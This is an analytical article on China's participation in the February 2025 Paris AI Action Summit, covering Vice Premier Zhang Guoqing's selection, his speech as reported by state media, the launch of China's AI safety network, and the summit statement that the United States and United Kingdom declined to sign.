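# Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

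## Why did China send Zhang Guoqing to Paris?

In its published statements, the Chinese government explained why it took part in the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but not why it sent Zhang Guoqing rather than a colleague. Zhang, one of China's four vice premiers, attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative and addressed the meeting. China signed the summit's closing statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Much of the public record of the trip comes from the Chinese government and state media.

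### The summit and its agenda

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, which brought governments, companies and researchers to the Grand Palais. It was the third in a series, after the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the summit that South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024.

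Bletchley was a small gathering about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, the British capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and around 100 side events. CSIS saw the change of name as the clearest sign that the subject had changed. "Action" meant the adoption of AI, and Macron wanted to convey optimism about it. The main themes were investment, culture, environmental sustainability and access to AI for poorer countries.

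Rojas (2025), in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, a report for the news agency AFP, described the hosts' aims. Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, promised a tone "neither catastrophising, nor naive". The French hoped to raise €2.5 billion over five years for a public-interest AI foundation and to showcase their own AI companies, and they had asked Modi to co-host to bring other governments on board. Nobody planned binding rules. Safety stayed on the programme, with an expert group due to report on the possible extreme dangers of general-purpose AI (Africanews, *Paris AI summit kicks off this week with a major focus*, 2025). But the meeting was largely about industry and investment, which limits how much Zhang's selection can prove about Chinese priorities.

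### What the office and the title mean

A vice premier is a deputy to the premier in the State Council, China's cabinet, and oversees a group of ministries. Zhang is listed third of the four vice premiers on the State Council's website, after Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng. But Communist Party rank matters more than cabinet rank. Zhang belongs to the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, but not to its Standing Committee, the seven who lead the country.

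A special representative is an official whom China's president names to stand in for him at a particular event, and the title lapses when the trip ends. The formal notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, put the title ahead of Zhang's party and government posts. The title probably had a practical use as well, since many countries sent a president or prime minister to Paris, and a delegate who stands in for a head of state can take a place among them. A photograph in *China willing to promote AI development with other countries*, from the state news agency Xinhua (2025), shows Zhang posing with heads of state and government after the summit.

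An editorial comment in the state newspaper China Daily (2025) said Zhang's presence showed the importance China attached to AI governance. A state newspaper would be expected to say this, so a comparison with Bletchley is better evidence. China's delegate there was a vice minister without the title. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy, called the difference a "significant elevation in diplomatic engagement".

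### Zhang's career and brief

Zhang, who was 60 at the time of the summit, rose through the arms industry. He studied electronic engineering in Changchun and then international trade, and joined Norinco, the state-owned weapons manufacturer, as a project manager for the Middle East. The World Economic Forum's *Zhang Guoqing* profile lists posts in the company's Tehran office and as director of its Middle East division. He earned a doctorate in economics at Tsinghua University while rising to vice-president and later party secretary of the company, according to China Daily's *Zhang Guoqing* (2018), an official biography. After Norinco he was mayor of Chongqing, mayor of Tianjin and party secretary of Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east. He joined the Politburo in October 2022 and became vice premier in March 2023.

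His responsibilities in the State Council are industry, information technology and work safety. (Work safety means the prevention of industrial accidents and has nothing to do with the safety of AI models.) Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, collected what he had said about AI on official tours, and the remarks are consistent:

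- In Shaanxi province, from 14 to 16 October 2023, he called for AI to strengthen "new industrialization", the party's term for upgrading the country's manufacturing.
- In Anhui, on 15 and 16 April 2024, he visited the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the carmaker Chery and the robot maker Efort. He urged officials to coordinate the deployment of general-purpose and specialised AI models and to promote "the deep integration of AI with manufacturing".
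- In Gansu, from 8 to 10 October 2024, he asked for more digital services for small and medium-sized firms and for trials of AI in industry.

As mayor of Tianjin in 2018, Zhang had already toured the AI institutes of two local universities and pressed both to turn research into commercial products. None of the remarks that Geopolitechs quoted concerns the risks of AI, but they come from short official accounts of factory tours, where the subject would be unlikely to come up.

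### The reports about Ding Xuexiang

The press initially expected a different vice premier, Ding Xuexiang. On 4 February, Rojas listed him with US Vice President JD Vance and Modi as the highest-profile representatives due in Paris. The foreign ministry announced on 7 February that Zhang would attend, but Africanews still listed Ding on 10 February, the day the summit opened.

Ding would have been a weightier choice. He is the executive vice premier, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which makes him the country's top official for science and technology. He had also just given the most pointed warning about AI that any Chinese leader had delivered abroad in some time. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected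 threat. He added that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which no driver can accelerate confidently on a highway, and he wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

Concordia AI found no earlier case of a Chinese leader applying "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international AI race. It also noted that top officials seldom use "gray rhino" for a specific risk, and that in finance its use had tended to coincide with government action. If Ding had travelled to Paris, the summit would have heard from the official who had given that warning less than three weeks earlier.

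The reason Zhang went instead of Ding is undocumented. The ministry's announcement does not mention Ding, and no journalist asks about him in the published transcript of that day's briefing. Beijing may not have changed its mind at all. Rojas attributed the news of Vance's attendance to a French diplomatic source but gave no source for Ding's, and no Chinese announcement of a trip by Ding has come to light. The ministry is usually reticent about travel plans. At the same briefing, its spokesman would not confirm a visit to Beijing by the Cook Islands' prime minister that New Zealand television had reported for that day, or a visit by Mongolia's prime minister the following week. The French may have expected Ding, or hoped for him, and given reporters his name before Beijing had decided.

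That explanation and the others are all inferences. Beijing may have decided that a meeting about adoption and investment called for the vice premier who handles industry. It may also have preferred not to put a Standing Committee member on the same stage as Vance during a trade war. An analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted by Africanews, thought it conceivable that Vance would make "quite a belligerent kind of speech". Avoiding Vance is the weakest explanation, because diplomats usually match rank with rank, which would have favoured the more senior Ding once Vance had confirmed. A premature press list requires the fewest assumptions, and it is compatible with the idea that Zhang's portfolio suited the event.

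### The reasons Beijing gave

Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian gave the official explanation on 7 February in reply to a question from China Daily (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025). He first mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi put forward in October 2023. He then said Zhang's attendance was "a step to implement the common understandings between the two presidents", Xi and Macron.

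The agreement dates from Xi's state visit to France in May 2024, on the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations, when the two governments issued a ten-point joint statement on AI and global governance. Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024) gives the full Chinese text. In the sixth point, China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 summit and its preparations, and in return invited France to the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual Shanghai event that China also uses for AI diplomacy. In the same point, the two sides welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, the safety-focused text that China had signed in 2023. They also undertook elsewhere in the statement to address the technology's "potential and actual risks", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). When Macron and Xi met in Beijing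 in December 2025, they cited the statement again in a text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025).

This explains China's presence in Paris well and Zhang's title fairly well, since Xi had made the promise and someone acting in his name kept it. It does not explain why China chose Zhang, because the joint statement did not specify the Chinese delegate's rank or ministry.

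Lin used the other two points of the announcement to promote two venues besides the French summit, the UN, where every state has a seat, and the 2025 WAIC in China. China hoped to use Paris to advance the UN Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that UN member states had adopted in September 2024. It also welcomed all countries to the WAIC, where they could help shape a governance framework "based on broad consensus". Ding had made the same case for the UN at Davos.

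### The DeepSeek moment

The announcement came at a good time for China. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released R1, an openly available model that rivalled OpenAI's systems and reportedly cost a fraction as much to train. Dang linked the two events in the South China Morning Post story *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, writing that China was sending its vice premier for industrial policy just as a small Chinese firm shook up the global AI race. The state-run Global Times made the same link in *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), which introduced the summit as the first since DeepSeek's success.

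Africanews concluded that DeepSeek's rise had also brought Chinese and French interests into line. Macron wanted to reduce the dominance of American companies and make room for Mistral, a French developer that, like DeepSeek, released open models. His office confirmed "talks" about hosting DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at the summit.

DeepSeek's model cannot be the reason China attended, because China had made its promise to France eight months before the model came out. The model could have encouraged Beijing to send someone senior, or someone from the industrial side of government, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and Lin did not mention DeepSeek.

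### Did the choice put development before safety?

Geopolitechs described Zhang as a "high-rank pro-AI industry official" and asked what his appointment meant for China's approach to AI governance. Beijing may have come to care more about spreading AI through the economy than about containing its dangers. That is consistent with the choice of Zhang, who had spent two years telling factory managers and local officials to use more AI, over the colleague who had spoken about brakes for AI. It is also consistent with the government's annual work report in March 2025, which, according to Concordia AI, added references to large models and to AI in robots but did not address AI safety.

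This reading infers too much from one personnel decision. France had built the summit around adoption, so an industry official was a natural delegate whatever Beijing thought about risk. Lin also paired development with safety. The ministry's English version refers to advancing "the development and security of AI", while Geopolitechs translated the phrase as "development and safety" (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both). This stock phrase proves little, but it isn't evidence that China had demoted safety either. Xi's actions after Zhang came home are more telling. On 28 February, Xi led a Politburo study session that treated AI safety as part of national security, and in the same week the government added AI risks to its national emergency response plan.

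Chinese institutions also used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network they presented as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told an audience there that China had set up the network with government support, as Tsinghua University's CISS reported in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). That support was not fully explicit, since weeks later Concordia AI was still waiting for the government itself to endorse the network publicly.

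The contrast between an industry official and a safety official is less sharp in China than it sounds, because the industrial side of the state, which Zhang oversees, also works on AI safety. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up an AI standards committee in December 2024 with a working group on safety and governance. In the same month, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed AI Safety Commitments, promising dedicated safety teams and rigorous testing of their models. These commitments also came out of the industrial side of the state. The industry body behind them works closely with a think tank under the ministry, and the think tank later asked the companies for details of what they had done. The commitments are voluntary and nobody enforces them.

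## What did Zhang say and do in Paris?

Zhang met President Macron, gave at least one speech and posed for the leaders' group photograph. Little else about the trip is on record. According to the foreign ministry's notice, he was in France from 9 to 12 February, but no known account describes what he did on the first or last day.

### Monday and Tuesday

Macron received Zhang at the Élysée Palace on Monday 10 February. *World leaders and tech giants converge in Paris for AI summit* (Fisayo-Bambi, 2025), a Euronews report, covers the visit in one sentence and an Associated Press photograph. Only Chinese state media have reported what the two men said. According to Xinhua, Zhang passed on Xi's greetings and said China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to develop relations "over the next 60 years". Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed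 France's "strategic autonomy", meaning that France and Europe should be able to act without depending on the United States.

Beijing has an obvious interest in quoting a European leader on that point, so its place in the readout may be a poor guide to the balance of the conversation. *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025), a shorter version from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, leaves it out. Both versions mention AI only in connection with the summit. No French account of the conversation has come to light.

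Zhang spoke that evening at a working dinner Macron hosted at the Élysée. The news site Worldcrunch reported that Vance left just before Zhang spoke. Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, which relays a story from The Telegraph, put his exit slightly later, when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". The Telegraph's source was Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner, who said Vance took the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism". If Worldcrunch has the timing right, Vance could not have been reacting to the speech. Vance gave no hint of a quarrel afterwards. In a press pool report kept by The American Presidency Project, Modi called the dinner "a very good get together" and Vance agreed that it was "very nice".

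On Tuesday the leaders held their plenary session at the Grand Palais, and Zhang joined the group photograph after the summit.

### The date of the speech

State media say that Zhang addressed the summit on Monday, but Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* had listed him as a speaker on Tuesday. He was to speak at a plenary due to start at 10 a.m., as were Vance and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

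The evidence better supports Monday as the day Zhang spoke. The readouts came out after the event, whereas the press list only showed what was planned. China Daily's copy of the Xinhua report is time-stamped 23:47 on Tuesday, which was 16:47 in Paris if the newspaper was using Beijing time. A reporter writing up a speech from that same morning would probably not have dated it to Monday. CGTN also gives Monday, as does a weekly brief on China from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, but the brief links to the Chinese government's English website and may only be repeating Xinhua. The accounts of the dinner are better confirmation because they come from outside the Chinese state and describe Zhang speaking on Monday night. There is no known report of him speaking at Tuesday's plenary.

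It is less certain that the dinner speech is the one described in the readouts. Xinhua refers to a "speech at the AI Action Summit" without giving the room or time. Other dignitaries, including the head of the World Trade Organization, made public remarks on Monday, and Zhang could also have spoken at a daytime session. The simplest explanation is that he spoke once, at the dinner, and state media reported this as his address to the summit.

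### The speech in the readouts

No transcript or Chinese-language readout of the speech has been found, only summaries. The fullest is Xinhua's, which covers what Zhang said in fewer than 200 words.

According to that summary, Zhang, the vice premier in charge of industry, said AI had become an important driving force of a new technological revolution and of "industrial transformation". He said China had always taken part in global cooperation on AI with "a highly responsible attitude", and the only example in the summary is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He called on the international community to develop AI for good, deepen cooperation on innovation, make AI's benefits more inclusive and improve global governance.

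At the end of the summary, Zhang invites developers from around the world to the Global Developer Conference in Shanghai from 21 to 23 February, less than two weeks later. CGTN instead says he invited all parties to the 2025 World AI Conference, which the foreign ministry had already promoted. He may have mentioned both events, with each outlet reporting only one. CGTN also omits one of the four calls, the one for "AI for good". These small differences show that the editors cut freely.

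DG Trésor's brief described the speech as defending developing countries' representation in AI governance and emphasising fair distribution of the benefits. Neither English readout mentions developing countries. The French officials may have had a fuller source, or they may have interpreted the word "inclusiveness" in light of what China usually says.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The four calls are too general to mean much without the Initiative behind them. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a set of documents that China submitted to a United Nations commission, contains the Initiative's full text in Chinese and English. The Initiative has a short preamble and 11 provisions, which are recommendations with no deadlines, numerical thresholds or enforcement body.

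The readouts do not connect the calls to particular provisions, so the matches below are inferences from the wording.

| Zhang's call | Closest provisions in the Initiative |
|---|---|
| Develop AI for good | Respect international law; prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals; be "prudent and responsible" about military AI |
| Deepen cooperation on innovation | Give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI; share knowledge and release technology as open source; oppose "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" |
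| Make the benefits more inclusive | Help developing countries and close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it; use AI for sustainable development |
| Improve global governance | Build consensus gradually, with respect for differences between countries; give developing countries more of a voice; discuss an international AI institution within the UN |

The first call matches the Initiative most closely, because the Initiative's English text also uses the phrase "developing AI for good." The second is the most political. "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls, such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Cooperation on innovation, as the Initiative describes it, therefore includes ending those limits.

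On the same day as Zhang's remarks, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded in Beijing to calls in the US Congress to limit the use of DeepSeek. Fisayo-Bambi reported that Guo said China opposed "drawing ideological lines", a phrase that also appears in the Initiative's fourth provision, and "overstretching national security concepts". State media left this complaint out of their reports of what Zhang told the summit.

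None of the four calls clearly corresponds to the fifth provision, the one closest to the work of AI safety researchers. It proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under it, developers should also make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The call to "improve global governance" is broad enough to include these measures, but nothing in the readouts indicates that Zhang meant it to. Several other provisions also have no counterpart in the calls, including those on privacy, discrimination, ethical review and obeying the laws of countries that buy AI products.

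### Safety, security and *anquan*

Xinhua reported that China wanted to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security" and share the achievements of AI. The Chinese word translated as "security" is almost certainly *anquan*, which also means "safety". *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, explains that *anquan* clearly refers to AI safety at the AI summits. It adds that the word is politically loaded in China because balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi's core messages.

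China has translated *anquan* inconsistently. The Chinese text of the Initiative calls for AI that is more *anquan*, reliable, controllable and fair, and the official English version translates *anquan* as "secure". The Shanghai Declaration, which the World AI Conference issued in July 2024, lists the same four qualities in Chinese, but its English version uses "safety". A foreign reader comparing the English texts could conclude that China had changed its emphasis in the nine months between them, although the Chinese wording had hardly changed.

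"Safeguard security" could therefore refer to several tasks, and the Initiative includes provisions on each. One is keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, and another is protecting data from theft and tampering. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order", which is closer to state security. A government could work hard on this last task and do very little about the dangers that led to the Bletchley summit. Zhang's published remarks do not indicate which task he meant.

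### What the readouts leave out

Neither readout names a specific danger from AI, only "opportunities and challenges." They contain no new commitment by China, no threshold at which a model would need extra precautions, and nothing about testing. They also don't mention the Bletchley Declaration or CnAISDA, which was about to hold its launch event at the same summit. They include no warning like Ding Xuexiang's in Davos about reckless competition.

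Zhang may still have discussed these subjects, because summaries this short leave out most of a speech. If the two summaries describe the dinner speech, both omit the praise of trade and the UN that Seux reported. The omissions are better evidence of the message Beijing wanted foreign readers to take from the visit, which was about cooperation and shared benefits.

### The rest of the Chinese presence

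Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the official delegation as "quite low-key" despite Zhang's rank. Chinese companies were more active, though not much more visible. Two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI developers that date from the Seoul summit. The organisers added their names to the summit's website two days before the summit opened and made no announcement. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance on environmentally sustainable AI.

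Most of the public comments on safety from Chinese participants came from academics and former officials at side events. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke on Monday at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. Her session, "Advancing the Science of AI Safety", also included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI.

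Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) summarizes her remarks at several times the length of the readouts of Zhang's speech. Fu said people in China mostly worry about AI safety on two levels. One is the use of AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management, where problems had already appeared and China had issued a series of regulations. The other is the development of the technology itself, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. She said Chinese scientists were "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers on these risks. Citing the Global AI Governance Initiative, she highlighted AI for good, as Zhang had, and risk-based testing, which does not appear in the readouts of his speech.

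Fu added geopolitical interference as a third level of concern. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at a 2019 meeting in Beijing that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for the poor prospects for cooperation. Her article *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), published later that month, repeated the complaint that some countries were trying to shut down "collaborative platforms".

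Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models was more worrying. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness made problems easier to spot. Their disagreement was about a specific risk, though China had a commercial stake in it because DeepSeek's success rested on an open model.

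Fu no longer held government office and was describing Chinese opinion rather than announcing policy. Her remarks are good evidence that Chinese experts take AGI seriously, but weaker evidence of what the State Council thought.

### The launch of CnAISDA

CnAISDA held its first public event on Tuesday, as an official side event of the summit. The network has eight members, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. DigiChina pointed out that its Chinese name translates as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

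The network gave foreign governments a Chinese counterpart to talk to. When the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina thought this was at least partly because China had no such institute. Fu said in Paris that China had set up a network instead of a single institute because many ministries, research bodies and companies already worked on safety, and a network let all of them take part. Geopolitechs suggested that no one institution led the field and that the government had perhaps not settled on an approach. The Chinese network had no secretariat or executive body. Geopolitechs expected it to represent China in talks with foreign institutes but thought that, unlike the British and American institutes, it was unlikely to test models itself in the short term.

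The launch's theme, "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", did not mention safety, but several speakers discussed it. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account, puts attendance at more than 60 experts from around the world. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, described five levels on the way to AGI, the last of them consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and the third. He called for security strategies at the model, individual and national levels. Wei Liang, CAICT's vice president, described draft standards for AI security and an industry safety benchmark for large models. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that security should create good conditions for innovation and should not become an excuse to sacrifice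 development.

Foreign guests made the most demanding proposals. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, supported a role for the UN but said it had limited capacity to deal with such challenges. He argued that preventing a loss of control over the most advanced AI would depend more on coordination among the few countries that can build it. His hosts' government, by contrast, wanted the UN to be the main forum.

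## What did China sign, and why did the United States and the United Kingdom decline?

China signed a short political declaration that creates no legal duties, contains no penalties and provides no way to check what signatories do. France and India issued it on 11 February as the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". A week earlier, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) had classed it as a "non-binding instrument".

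### The text

The Paris statement has six paragraphs. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories affirm six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that benefit workers and sustainable growth
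- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

The practical measures are modest. The signatories note that "founding members" have launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, and recognise a need for more research on jobs.

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that Macron's press office released on the day, has a footnote limiting it to "civil applications and use of AI only". The Canadian copy lacks this footnote. The limit excludes military AI but does not obviously exclude policing or domestic surveillance, neither of which the text mentions.

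The phrase "human rights based" drew the most attention to China's signature. The signatories credit the summit with an approach "that will enable AI to be human rights based", among other qualities. Later they list human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity as subjects for "a global reflection". Neither passage obliges a government to change what it does at home. China had also accepted similar language in May 2024, when Xi and Macron, in a joint statement as recorded by Kankanews, stressed respect for "sovereignty and fundamental rights" in AI.

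The statement is more specific about the UN. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact.

In the three-sentence paragraph on safety, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They do not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of human control or model testing. The final paragraph names four coming events as "AI milestones", including China's 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

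### How the wording changed

The drafters had settled nearly all of this before China announced Zhang's trip on 7 February. *Leaked*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduces a full draft dated 30 January that has the six priorities, the human rights wording, the safety paragraph and the reference to the WAIC in their final form. The European Commission had shown member states drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and sent them what it called the final version on 4 February. Every member state had approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

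One sentence differs between versions of the statement. In the version annexed to the Council of the European Union's note of 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This probably refers to a summit working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it met for seven months to chart the field. In both the January draft and the final text, the signatories instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums, which commits them to less. It is unclear why the weaker sentence appears both before and after the stronger one, but the EU may have been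 working from a parallel draft.

The Élysée's version also has two footnotes that the EU note lacks. One lists the founders of the public-interest platform. The other links the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process whose founding texts reserve policy authority over the internet to states. China would welcome that qualification, but so would many other governments, and nobody has reported who asked for it.

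### What China sought

No published record describes China's part in the negotiations. China offered in May 2024 to help prepare the summit, so it may have been one of the 29 states in the working group, but no list of those states has come to light. EU documents do show when member states saw drafts and that the text changed in response to their comments.

The remaining evidence is that the statement matches what Beijing said it wanted. It includes both the Global Digital Compact and the WAIC, which the foreign ministry had promoted when it announced Zhang's trip. The drafts also changed in ways that suited China. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the latest drafts had scaled back expectations on human rights, job protection and the environment. They also gave more prominence to UN bodies and less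 to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

None of this proves that China obtained the changes. Developing countries generally prefer the UN too, and France had its own reasons to want a text that many governments could sign. The reference to the WAIC is the most likely Chinese request, since no other country had as much interest in it. But it could just as well have been a French courtesy after the exchange of invitations in 2024.

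In return, France got something small in the statement, which describes the summit's work as "in line with the Paris Pact for People and the Planet", a French-led initiative on development and climate finance. In May 2024 China had promised only to study that pact carefully.

### Counting the signatories

Published totals of signatories range from "more than 30" countries to more than 60, largely because people counted different things. The Élysée's first list has 73 numbered entries, which cover 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice, and 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Canada's list adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Iceland's government published a list with the same two organisations and 61 countries, probably because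 more governments signed after the summit.

Chinese sources give different numbers of countries. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily (2025) gave "around 60 countries" and repeated the "human rights-based" wording for its English readers. China's State Council (2025) wrote of leaders and senior representatives "from more than 30 countries". The lower figure may count only countries whose leaders or senior officials were in Paris. China is on all three government lists.

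### The agreements China did not join

China signed the general statement but does not appear among the backers of the summit's more concrete projects. The Élysée's footnote names nine founding members of the public-interest platform: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* reported that Current AI, the partnership set up to fund such work, had $400 million to start with, and did not list China among the governments backing it. Staying out was not unusual. Italy, for example, approved the statement but reserved its position on the platform because it had too few details.

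Baidu and Lenovo joined the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which had 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* lists nine countries, including the United Kingdom but not China. China probably did not join, though the tenth country is unidentified. The United Kingdom also signed a cybersecurity agreement, but no evidence has emerged that China did.

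### Did the statement praise China?

On 12 February the state broadcaster CCTV asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun to describe the outcome. Guo said the summit released the statement and "spoke highly of China's effort" in getting a resolution on AI capacity-building through the UN General Assembly (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025).

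The statement contains no such praise. It acknowledges "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in a long list of initiatives that also includes the work of the OECD and the G7, but does not name the countries that proposed the resolutions. There were at least two in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. According to Fortune (2024), both warned of AI's dangers while promoting its benefits, and China proposed its own because of the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. The Paris signatories do stress the need to help developing countries with "capacity-building", the subject of the Chinese resolution, but they do not credit China for it.

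The grammatical subject of Guo's sentence is the summit, not the statement, so he could have meant compliments that delegates gave in person. But a listener is unlikely to have understood it that way, and no independent account records such compliments. His other claim, that the text names the WAIC as a milestone, is correct.

### Britain's reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but a spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following the United States: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In July 2025 a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same two objections in almost the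 same words.

Many observers found Britain's explanation hard to follow. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times story reposted by Unique Tokens, quotes a person close to the government calling the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it lacked substance. Scholars quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* thought Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

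The denial is still somewhat credible. Britain joined the sustainability coalition even though the environment was one of the subjects the Americans reportedly objected to. Its stated complaint is also accurate, since the text is vague on governance and does not cover national security. But Britain could have signed while making the same complaint. Alignment with Washington probably made refusing more attractive, though no document shows how much it mattered.

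### The American refusal

The United States has given no official reason for declining. Reuters reported on the day that it "did not immediately explain", and Vance did not mention the statement in his speech.

Press reports and think tanks give several motives for the US refusal. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, relayed a report in The Times that the United States had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environment or the UN. CSIS also cited the references to inclusivity and diversity as a motive.

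The draft of 30 January does not mention existential risk, so if the Americans demanded that it be left out, either the drafters had already agreed or the French had nothing to concede. The draft and the final text both mention the environment and the UN, which are therefore more plausible obstacles. The change of US administration also mattered, because the Trump administration was presented with a text that, according to Axios, had been drafted with input from the Biden administration, which left office three weeks before the summit.

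In *Remarks*, his speech on Tuesday, Vance (2025) described what the new administration wanted instead. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety and made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He also attacked European rules on privacy and online content, including the policing of "so-called misinformation". That criticism would have been hard to reconcile with the statement's promise to address risks to "information integrity", though no report gives this as a reason for the refusal.

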